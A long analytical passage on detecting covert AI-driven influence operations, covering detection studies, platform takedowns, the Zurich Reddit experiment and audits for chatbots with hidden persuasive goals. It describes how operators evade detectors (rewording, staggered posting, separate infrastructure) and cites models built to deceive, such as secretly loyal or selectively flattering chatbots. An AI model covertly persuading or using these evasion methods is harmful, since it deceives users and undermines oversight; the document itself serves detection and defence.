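Similarity scores cannot show whether a coordinated group is honest. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues leave that judgement to a human analyst who reads the posts. Labellers tend to see bots among people they disagree with, and an analyst could similarly misjudge a cluster of political opponents as dishonest.

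### What a language model removes

Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that an operator might use a language model to reword messages, but they expected the accounts to keep using the same hashtags to reach the same people. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to vary their posting rhythms too, perhaps by imitating the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what is left when an operator does this. They collected messages from 195 real Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added fictional campaigns written by a language model. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels belonged to each one.

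| Trace | AUC when the campaign left it | How the operator removed it | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Had each channel reword the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts within minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link | 1.00 | Left out the link | No use |

None of these changes takes the operator much effort. The message itself was harder to disguise. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a model that represents the meaning of each English or Russian post as a list of numbers, and counted how often two channels posted nearly the same thing within six hours. When channels pushed the message four times a day, this count gave an AUC of 1.00, even if half of them wrote in Russian and half in English.

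Campaigns that posted a vague message once a day mostly escaped detection. The AUC was still 0.94 when the channels reworded the message and 0.87 when each channel put it in its own voice. But an analyst who checked the ten channels ranked most suspicious would have found, on average, one campaign channel in the first case and 0.3 in the second, because some real news channels resembled each other more than the campaign channels did. A patient persuasion agent could bring up its message even less often. These channels gave one post in eleven to their message, while Velez and colleagues' covertly instructed chatbot raised its subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

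A lower threshold catches more of a quiet campaign but mistakes more real channels for part of it. At the threshold that caught 80% of the channels restating the message in their own voices, the detector also flagged 16.6% of real channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so these percentages are rough. Channels that relayed the same news agencies or echoed the same government were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

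Successful persuasion makes this worse. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran a simulation in which language models played the ordinary channels too. After some of these channels saw a campaign's message, they began repeating it in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign. A platform that acted on those flags would punish people the campaign had persuaded.

### Agents that share a goal

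In *TeleTwin*, the researchers decided what each campaign would post and when. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, instead gave agents a goal and observed what they did. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users based on real Twitter profiles, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

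The campaigners worked under three conditions. In the "common goal" condition, they knew only their goal. In the "teammates" condition, they also knew who the other campaigners were. In the "joint planning" condition, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, and another agent combined the proposals into a shared strategy. The table gives averages over three runs of each condition.

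| Measure | Common goal | Teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to other campaigners | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of ties among campaigners | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of text | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing their teammates raised agents' coordination almost as much as planning together did. They write that no agent received guidelines on how to coordinate, but in their appendix they describe the "teammates" prompt as adding explicit instructions for coordination. Some of the increase may therefore come from agents following those instructions.

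The "common goal" column is more interesting for detection, because these agents didn't know they had teammates, yet 82% of their reposts went to other campaigners. If they had chosen at random among the other 49 agents, the figure would have been about 18%. Their posts also resembled one another much more than ordinary agents' posts did. That gap can't be due to the model, because the ordinary agents used it too. The likely reason is that ten agents with nearly the same instructions looked for the same hashtag and made the same case. So even if an operator forbids all contact between agents, their activity can still show a pattern that links them.

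The simulation probably made that trace too easy to see. Nobody told the campaigners to hide, and their job was to spread one hashtag. The ordinary agents included opponents of the candidate, so they were bound to differ from each other more than the campaigners did. A harder test would compare the campaigners with the candidate's sincere supporters. An operator could also give every agent a different persona, argument and audience. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) lists this kind of configurability as one reason coordinated agents would be hard to detect.

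### Similar agents with different owners

Two agents can also behave alike because they run on the same model, even if their owners have no connection. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts over who would take which goal, without discussion. With five of the seven models tested, they settled more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, and with one model 99%. An operator could use this to coordinate agents that never exchange a message. But matching choices are therefore weaker evidence of a common operator than they would be among people.

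Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how large the problem could become by simulating agents that were based on different real channels but all used one model and reacted to the same news. Before the researchers added any campaign, the typical channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than among the real channels. The detector had perfectly identified reworded campaigns that pushed their message four times a day in the real data, but in the simulation its AUC for campaigns posting at that rate was only about 0.6. The effect should be smaller on a real platform, where users have different models, prompts and interests, but it will presumably grow as more people let a model write their posts.

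*Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, for apparently independent agents with the same operator. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one warning sign: identical posts, posting in the same ten-minute periods, numbered variants of one name, or replying to themselves. A family of seven agents with nearly the same name probably has one owner. Identical posts are weaker evidence, because two owners may have given the same model the same template. Only 20 agents showed three or more of the signs, and nobody has a list of the true owners to check them against.

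### When there is no group to find

A similarity network needs at least two coordinated accounts, so it can't expose a single agent that spends months in one forum, winning over its regulars one by one. The agent may share opinions and favourite links with some of the people there, but other members do too, so these similarities don't distinguish it from them.

Coordination in private conversations is harder for outside researchers to detect, even though the group may be large. An operator could run a thousand agents, each steering one person towards the same conclusion. The agents might repeat the same arguments almost word for word, and a detector that could compare the conversations would probably flag the repetition. But outside researchers have no public posts, links or timestamps from which to build the network. Only a company that holds the messages, or the account records behind them,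 could make the comparison.

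## How platforms find and remove influence operations

Platform investigators use login, device and phone records that outsiders can't see to take down influence operations. They remove these operations mainly for deception and coordination. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company removes networks for working together under false identities, whatever they post. That rule applies equally to operations run by hand and by software.

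### From a lead to a removal

An investigation may start when an automated system detects odd behaviour, or with a tip from the police, an intelligence agency or another company. In 2019 Twitter warned Facebook about accounts that were attacking Hong Kong's protest movement, and DW reported that Facebook had a state-backed operation too. In 2026 OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then found a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel but run from Russia. Outsiders seldom learn how an investigation began. Meta's latest report covers nine networks in its main case studies but explains how the company found only four of them, and for three of those it mentions only Meta's own investigations.

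The later steps are easiest to follow in an American case from July 2024, because the FBI had to justify a search warrant to a court. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* summarises the FBI's affidavit. An unnamed US agency had told the FBI that two employees of RT, a Russian state news organisation, were behind software for running fake accounts on X. The FBI obtained the email addresses behind suspect accounts from X, and many of the addresses used unfamiliar domains. The domain seller's records showed that the buyer had used a false identity and connected through Lithuania.

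A Google account associated with the domains was more useful. Somebody had opened it from a Russian IP address and listed a second account as its recovery email. The second account listed a third, which dated from December 2015, years before the operation began. The phone number on the third account led to one of the two RT employees in the original tip.

The operators had registered 968 accounts using email addresses from just two domains. Owning the domains let them create as many addresses as they liked, and their software could answer X's confirmation emails automatically. This made the accounts easy to create, but the shared domains also meant that anyone with X's records could start from one account and find the rest, a step investigators call expansion.

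Attribution, or working out who is responsible, is often less certain. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, points out that login and device data may convince a platform that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Outsourcing makes attribution harder. Meta traced one network in France and Spain to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. Twitter had stronger evidence in 2019. China blocks Twitter, but *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019) reports that some of the accounts involved had connected from specific mainland IP addresses that were exempt from the block, which suggests official permission.

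The platform then removes the accounts and may publish what it found. In the RT case, X suspended a significant number of the 968 accounts before the government acted, according to the Justice Department (2024), and suspended the rest afterwards. The operators had started buying infrastructure in April 2022, more than two years earlier. Publishing the findings helps others look for the same operators. Twitter released every tweet by the core accounts in the Hong Kong case, and most tests of similarity networks later took their labels from archives like this one. Meta still publishes technical traces from its cases.

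### Blocking accounts in bulk

Most removals involve no such investigation. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a Meta representative told Canada's parliament that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year. It also stops millions of attempts to create accounts every day. De Wolfe reports in *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts* that X told British MPs it had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year, although it has only about 300 million monthly users. Totals can be this high because a script can open a new account as soon as it loses one, so they reflect the number of attempts more than the number of operators.

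Influence operations involve very few accounts by comparison. The figures for the 12 networks that Meta itemises in its latest report add up to 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and 1,259 of those belonged to a single influence-for-hire operation in Israel. Half of the networks had fewer than 35 accounts.

Bulk detection relies on signs that accounts were mass-produced. In one case Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. They had posted little or nothing, so a behavioural classifier had nothing to examine, but they stood out because of their registration details and their script-generated Hindi names, which no Hindi speaker would use. Meta thinks the owner was ageing them for later use in scams. In another scam network, of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of the accounts. X has run sweeps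 against chatbots that reply to other people's posts. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes one that removed 42,000 accounts.

These methods work against automation and mass registration. Someone who opens ten accounts by hand over several months leaves few of the signs these methods detect, and ten accounts would be enough for an operation of the size Meta usually describes.

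### The published cases

The table lists the main cases from Twitter and X.

| Announced | Accounts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 936 core accounts and about 200,000 others | Attacked the Hong Kong protest movement |
| September 2019 | 4,302 | Targeted the same protests |
| 2020 | 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers | Formed another network linked to the Chinese state |
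| July 2024 | 968 | Promoted Russian government positions while posing largely as Americans |
| August 2026 | About 200,000 | About 200 criticised American AI data centres; X did not describe the rest |
| October 2026 | More than 13,000, in three operations | Posted and amplified content about American candidates and public figures |

The September 2019 figure comes from Hong Kong Free Press (2019), and the 2020 figures come from Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest*.

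The largest takedowns mostly involved accounts that had done very little. Twitter suspended the 200,000 accounts in 2019 before they were substantially active, and many had been opened only after its first suspensions. In August 2026, X said that 200 of the 200,000 accounts in a bot farm it took down, or one in a thousand, were "posting in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no further information about the operators, their ties to China or how many people the posts had reached.

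In October, X linked three influence operations on its platform to Iran, Russia and China. It found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations", according to Dominican Republic Post's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), which carries an Al Jazeera report. Without a breakdown of the 13,000 suspended accounts, nobody outside X can tell how many tried to persuade anyone.

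Meta has the longest continuous record. Its own list of reports (Meta, 2024) begins in September 2017. An unofficial tally, the *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard*, counts 214 operations in 71 reports between April 2018 and the end of 2025, though some were other kinds of threat. By August 2026, Meta had traced networks to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). The ranking covers only networks Meta found and attributed, so a country with more careful operators would rank lower than it should.

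The number of accounts is also a poor guide to reach. One network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria had 88 accounts, but only about 500 people followed its Instagram accounts. The French and Spanish network had 14 accounts, but its 24 Facebook Pages had about 184,200 followers, some of whom may have been fake. Likes are a more direct measure. DiResta reports that six networks from China and Iran that targeted the 2022 US midterms posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

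### The accounts nobody removed

A count of removals doesn't include the accounts that the platform missed. If a platform removes R accounts belonging to influence operations, and its recall is r, then

accounts missed = R × (1/r − 1)

X's October announcement, which covered 13,000 accounts, doesn't show how many X missed. Even if all 13,000 were correctly identified, X missed about 1,400 others if its recall (the share of such accounts it found) was 90%, and 117,000 if it was 10%.

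Companies publish percentages that can look like recall but don't measure it. Meta's representative told the Canadian parliament that the company had identified over 99% of the two billion fake accounts before any user reported them. Those two billion are only the accounts Meta removed. The percentage could be just as high if Meta had missed half of all the fakes, since people don't report an account that has fooled them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten removals of content was a mistake, which implies a precision of about 90%. That figure covers removals under any of Meta's rules, and it doesn't measure recall either.

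Estimating a platform's recall requires finding fake accounts without the platform's help and then checking how many it has removed. In Cresci and colleagues' study of social spambots, Twitter's recall measured this way ranged from almost perfect for the scam-link bots to zero for the Amazon spammers.

Golbeck ran a cleaner test by buying fake retweets, and hundreds of the accounts that supplied them were still on Twitter years later. Neither test is much evidence about operators who don't sell to the public, and both were done before Twitter was sold and renamed X.

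X's staff have made conflicting statements about how many fake accounts remain. Wifredo Fernández, who handles government affairs for X, told the British MPs that he was "quite confident" the remaining accounts were authentic. Early in 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that China had "a pool of 5-10 million accounts" registered before X tightened its sign-up process. Tighter sign-up checks don't remove existing accounts. Bier accused the Chinese government of using the pool to flood search results with pornographic advertising during political unrest, so that people couldn't find news. If the pool was that large, the 200,000 accounts that X reported in August were equal to 2% to 4% of it.

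The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* remarks on how casually Bier made such a serious allegation. There is independent evidence for part of it. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* reports that during the November 2022 protests, such advertisements often came from accounts that had been silent for years.

The evidence that the government was responsible is weaker. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found more than a thousand spam accounts in Chinese-language searches. The gambling advertisements led to what seemed to be working betting sites, so at least some of the spammers were probably just selling something. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* adds that spam on Chinese city names existed before the protests,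 and that outsiders see only what moderators have left up. A sudden flood of spam can therefore mean that spammers posted more or that the platform removed less.

### Operators who come back

Some networks return after a takedown, and the best example is the Chinese operation known as Spamouflage. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, first identified it in 2019, and Meta linked it to Chinese law enforcement in 2023. A year later, its accounts were posing as American voters (Michigan Public, 2024). On 30 October 2026, about two weeks after X's suspensions, Graphika described new Spamouflage activity on X, including an account that seemed to replace one that had been removed. Seven years of removals had therefore not ended the operation. This doesn't prove that the October takedown failed, because it isn't known whether the China-linked network that X had just suspended was part of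 Spamouflage.

Graphika also found an account with more than 200,000 followers that posed as a blog about Philippine culture but had begun to post pro-China and divisive American content. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) explains that Graphika could not tell from outside X whether someone had hijacked or bought the account. X could at least check whether the login addresses and devices changed when the account's subject changed.

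Operators also adapt. Meta first reported Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating news sites, in 2022. Its activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026, resumed in March with Hungary as a new target, and returned to France and Germany in May. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it started smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta concludes that disruption displaces such threats and rarely eliminates them.

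An operator can also switch from fake accounts to paid advertising. In 2022, Twitter and Meta removed well over 100 accounts from operations linked to the Pentagon. DiResta (2026) reports in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that later Pentagon campaigns reached millions of people through advertising.

Removal still has some value. Meta reports that its automated systems block most of Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them, and an operator who keeps starting again has trouble building an audience. But content can stay up after the accounts that spread it are suspended. WWNO's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group* (2024) reported that before the 2024 US election, X suspended accounts that had spread fabricated videos about voting, but copies of two of the three videos stayed up.

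### Turning reports and blocks against other people

Platforms rely partly on users to report abuse, and operators have exploited this. In mass reporting, a group files false complaints about a critic or journalist, hoping the platform will suspend that person. ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook* mentions that Meta removed a network in Indonesia for this, and one in India for brigading (ganging up on people to harass or silence them). If a platform gives every report equal weight, a hundred fake accounts can get one real person removed. A platform can give less weight to reports from new or linked accounts, but it has to identify the linked accounts first.

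Other operators avoid being reported. The French and Spanish network first ran harmless patriotic ads to build an audience without triggering Meta's checks on political ads, then posted political material to those followers. An Iranian operation kept reserve accounts so that its media brands would survive a suspension.

A polite and helpful persuasion agent would attract few reports. It could also get its opponents reported, and language models make this easier because they can word each complaint differently.

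### What changed after 2022

Twitter released data on the six midterm networks to approved researchers on 26 October 2022. Elon Musk bought the company the next day and soon laid off about half of its staff, including part of the trust and safety team, which handles abuse and manipulation. The company ended free data access for researchers in 2023. DiResta describes the August 2026 announcement as X's first public takedown in years.

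Outside researchers used the shared data to check the platforms' claims. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. The analyses examined whom the accounts impersonated, whether anyone paid attention to them, and whether the evidence supported the platform's attribution. The observatory also studied the Pentagon-linked accounts, so its work was not limited to operations by America's adversaries. X provided no comparable data with its August 2026 announcement.

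The US government also closed units that had monitored foreign campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lost its mandate in December 2024, and the department shut the successor office in April 2025. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned platforms about foreign operations.

Supporters of the closures argue that these units had helped to suppress lawful speech by Americans. Sarah Rogers, the Under Secretary of State for Public Diplomacy, has accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. Supporters worry that a government could get around the constitutional limits on censorship by passing names to a university group, which passes them to a platform that doesn't want to offend its regulators. The low engagement figures also support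 their case, since an operation that almost nobody notices is a weak reason to take that risk. Bot detectors' record of flagging ordinary people supports it as well.

DiResta, who helped run the university partnership that Rogers criticised, replies that the documents don't support the accusation. The centre sent the partnership 15 relevant tips about the election, of which 13 mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth a platform's attention, and none of the 15 asked for anyone to be censored. DiResta has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the full documents are public. They answer the accusation about this one channel, but not the wider question of how much pressure platforms felt from other officials.

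Rogers welcomed X's August takedown as a move towards exposing propaganda. Both sides therefore seem to accept that platforms should find and name covert foreign networks, and they disagree mostly about the role of government and outside researchers. X's recent cases suggest that a platform can still remove many accounts without help from either. But the RT case began with a government tip, and such leads are probably scarcer now. It has also become harder to check what a platform says it removed.

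### Private signals and LLM agents

An LLM agent needs an account, which requires an email address or phone number, a device (real or simulated) and a network connection. Better writing does not hide any of these. The table gives an assessment, based on the cases above, of how much each signal would help.

| Private signal | What it can reveal | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Many accounts on one connection, or a server where a home connection would be normal | Each account has its own ordinary connection in the right country |
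| Device details | Hundreds of accounts on a few machines | Each account has its own device |
| Email and recovery addresses | A common owner, and sometimes a name | The operator has kept them separate from the first day |
| Phone numbers and payments | A shared supplier, or a currency that doesn't fit the persona | The operator uses intermediaries or buys no advertising |
| Registration records | Accounts opened in bursts by a script | The operator opens a few by hand |
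| Change of control | An account that switches device, country and subject together | The operator has run the account from the start |

These signals mostly reveal common control or a false location, though a server address is a weak sign of automation. They can't show that an account has a persuasive goal. They also produce false positives, because a mobile network may put thousands of customers behind one address, families share computers, and many people in China can reach X only by disguising where they are. An investigator would want several signals to agree before removing an account.

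Operators already know about most of these signals. The software in the RT case gave each persona a network address that matched its supposed location, according to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). One network that Meta removed in 2026 used only American and Canadian addresses, and another used clean devices so that its accounts would have little in common, but Meta still traced both to Iran.

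Meta concludes from such cases that behavioural and technical detection remains effective, even though every network in its report used generative AI in some form. This is encouraging, particularly because Meta caught the Israeli operation, whose automated accounts used a model to write comments that fitted the conversation. But the report wouldn't include a network that had escaped those methods. Meta also wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use autonomous agents extensively at scale, so its record mostly covers people who use AI as a tool.

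The number of accounts probably matters more to whether an operation is caught than the quality of the model. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of making a traceable mistake with any one account, such as logging in once from the office, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is about 10% with ten accounts and almost 100% with 1,000. Investigators can then use shared infrastructure to trace the other accounts from the first. An operator can prevent that by giving every account its own infrastructure, which is affordable for ten accounts but hardly for thousands.

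Longer operations give platforms more chances to detect an agent. An agent that spends months winning people's trust has to log in hundreds of times, and it could make a mistake each time. Its private conversations may also help the platform find it. The RT software could answer direct messages but mostly avoided them because replying in real time was difficult. An LLM agent can do this easily, but a platform could notice one account holding long conversations with an unusual number of strangers, even if encryption hid the words. Salespeople and campaign volunteers do the same, so this pattern would only justify a closer look.

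The FBI's advisory also suggests that platforms consider checking that a human creates and operates each account, much as banks check their customers. This would make a thousand agents much harder to run. It would do less to stop someone running only a few, because a real person can pass the check and then hand the account to a model. It would also take anonymity away from users who need it.

A single agent on its own phone, with a local number and a home connection, would give a platform almost nothing to link.

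## Inferring a hidden persuasive goal

In June 2026, OpenAI exposed a covert campaign against data centres, probably run from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes comments claiming that new AI data centres were making power more expensive for average families. The wording of these comments can't distinguish the covert campaign from other senders. A resident with a high bill could post the same comment in good faith, as could a local campaign's declared bot, and an honest assistant might write it for anyone who wanted help with a letter to the council.

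A platform can therefore identify a machine without learning the motive behind it. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination and false identities, not at what posts mean, so that nobody has to rule on what is true. They add that AI tools could help people with little time or weak language skills take part in politics, provided they use the tools openly. Focusing on coordination and false identities is probably the right priority for a platform dealing with swarms, but it doesn't help with an openly artificial chatbot that works for a hidden sponsor.

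### Signs of a goal

One message is weak evidence of a hidden persuasive goal, because a goal is a tendency across many conversations. The most obvious sign is that an agent repeatedly steers conversations on different topics toward the same position. If people ask about heating, holidays and pensions, and the agent keeps bringing up the same tax proposal, it may have instructions to promote it, although a sincere activist can be just as single-minded.

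Contradictory claims to different audiences are harder to explain innocently than arguments chosen to suit the listener, which most people use. Few people tell farmers that a trade deal will raise food prices and tell shoppers that it will lower them. An investigator has to see both conversations to notice the contradiction. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a model that gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so someone who read only the Anthropic users' conversations would have seen a friendly chatbot.

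Readers can easily miss what an agent leaves out. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and in one condition they were instructed to hide this. They succeeded more by disparaging the alternatives than by praising the sponsored product, and they influenced far more people than noticed the steering. An investigator should therefore pay as much attention to how an agent treats the rival option as to how it treats the one it favours. One way to do this is to list the main points on each side beforehand and count how many from each side the agent mentions.

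All three signs can also come from a bias the model picked up in training without its operator's knowledge. An undisclosed sponsor is better evidence because it shows whose goal the agent serves and that somebody concealed it. Investigators usually find sponsors through payments, leaks or company records, and seldom through what the agent writes.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a city offers residents a free chatbot, and a journalist suspects that somebody has instructed it to favour Ahmed over Baker in the race for mayor. The journalist writes conversations in which a resident asks for practical help and mentions planning to vote for Ahmed, then makes a second set that is identical except that the name is Baker. Assistants who can't see the names judge whether each reply tries to talk the resident out of their choice. A fair chatbot should do so about equally often in both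 sets, unless there is a good reason to treat the candidates differently, such as a criminal conviction.

The number of conversations depends on how often the chatbot pushes. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made a similar comparison with a model that they had trained to favour one politician secretly. When they questioned it with full knowledge of the loyalty, it behaved loyally 18% of the time for that politician and 4–8% of the time when they substituted four others. If the chatbot discourages 18% of Baker's voters (p₁) and 6% of Ahmed's (p₂), the number of conversations needed in each set is

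n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a factor of 7.85, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs 112 conversations in each set. A typical result would be 20 discouraging replies to Baker's voters and 7 to Ahmed's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

| What the journalist is testing | Rates in the two sets | Conversations per set | Total |
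|---|---|---|---|
| A frequent push on a known subject | 18% and 6% | 112 | 224 |
| A rare push on a known subject | 3.4% and 1% | 583 | 1,166 |
| A frequent push on any one of 100 subjects | 18% and 6% | 265 per subject | 53,000 |

The 3.4% in the second row is how often Velez and colleagues' covertly instructed chatbot raised its subject, while the 1% is an assumption. The third row requires so many conversations because a hundred tests at the usual standard would produce about five false alarms, so each test has to be a hundred times stricter. Testing every subject briefly and then retesting the most suspicious ones with new conversations would require fewer overall.

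Test conversations also have to resemble real ones. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tests chatbots whose operators nudge them towards sponsored products, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. Across ten open models, the most effective short instruction from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average. A journalist who asked for comparison tables might therefore miss the bias in a chatbot that steers people who chat normally.

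A clear difference between the sets would show that the chatbot steers people, but not that anyone told it to. In one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, a small model they had never trained to be loyal still gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. The journalist should therefore run the same conversations on the underlying model without the city's instructions. If the difference disappears, somebody probably added the steering.

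Another approach is to compare the suspect with systems whose instructions are known. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, apply it to three problems, one of which is identifying a covert persuasive bias in a chatbot's instructions from its answers alone. They convert each system's answers into lists of numbers and train a classifier on the distances between systems. Their formula for a sufficient number of questions is

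m = ln(δ / 2r) / ln(ρ), rounded up

Here r is the number of separate ways the systems' answers can differ, ρ is the largest share of questions that are uninformative about any one of those differences, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If there is one relevant difference, 96.6% of questions are uninformative about it and δ is 5%, 107 questions are enough. Asking that many guarantees only that some classifier could do better than guessing, and only if the investigator has enough labelled systems. The journalist could make labelled systems by giving one model biased instructions and another neutral ones, but these systems would have to resemble the city's chatbot.

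### The experiment on r/changemyview

These tests require a chatbot that will answer hundreds of questions. Accounts on a public forum don't have to answer any, and outsiders rarely learn the truth about them, though in one case they did because the operators admitted it.

To test whether a language model could change people's minds, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports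 more than 1,700 comments, or roughly a dozen a day, on a forum with 3.8 million members. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points out that people checked the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not autonomous agents.

The researchers opened 34 accounts. Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of them, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without notifying its owner. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, the number left after subtracting the banned ones.

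Reddit's spam filters caught 62% of the accounts, but it isn't known what triggered the bans, how many comments people had already read by then, or how many ordinary newcomers the same filters banned. These filters are designed to detect spam and automation, so the bans are not evidence that Reddit had recognised an attempt to persuade.

Users did not publicly expose the experiment either, despite four months of comments in a forum full of practised arguers, though some may have had private suspicions. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators found out when the researchers wrote to them as part of a planned disclosure.

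Looking for accounts that consistently pushed one position might not have exposed these. The forum exists to challenge posted opinions, so accounts that followed its customs would have argued for different sides at different times. Their hidden goal was to test whether persuasion worked, which doesn't favour any party or policy. The false identities were the better clue, because an investigator who compared one account's comments over several months might have found contradictions in its life story.

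The results are unpublished except for a draft that 404 Media obtained, and they would leave questions open even if the figures were right. A user who announces a change of mind may change it back within a week. Members of this forum have asked for counterarguments, unlike most people on social media. The model's skill would also be hard to separate from the effect of the invented identities, since a comment about sexual assault carries more weight when the writer claims to be a survivor. Because people reviewed the comments, the experiment can't show how well unsupervised agents would have done.

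Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that their university's ethics committee had approved it and that the work could help communities protect themselves, according to techwormom.pages.dev's *Researchers secretly used AI on Reddit spark outrage*. In an apology quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they maintained that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. Reddit banned the accounts and sent the university formal legal demands.

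The moderators had helped more than a dozen academic teams, and considered an OpenAI study acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum. An archive can't show whether a live community would notice bots, so the researchers had a reason to want a field test. But that didn't mean they had to impersonate a survivor of sexual assault to people who had never agreed to take part. Velez and colleagues later tested a hidden goal on people enrolled in a study.

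### What model suppliers can read

A model supplier, unlike a forum's moderators, can read what operators type into its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two cases, a Russian one the company called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior, and those reports revealed what they were doing and why. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that they wanted a shortcut at work like everyone else, and that it helped to get them caught. OpenAI found that operators of the Chinese campaign in June had also used ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid discovery.

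The model wrote only a small part of the Russian campaign's material, such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. People wrote much of the rest. Under the name Mia Clark, the operators ran a research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. It published more than 60 articles, many of them original work by local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. An AI-text detector would have classified those articles as human-written, and interviews with the researchers would not have revealed the hidden goal, which belonged to the people who paid them.

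The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. Stories about such events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at Category 5 on a six-point scale, the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted. That rating rests on outside reactions that others can check. The operators' own reports are less reliable evidence of impact, since they also took credit for events in which they had played no part. However, an operator's private messages can still be excellent evidence of what the operator wanted.

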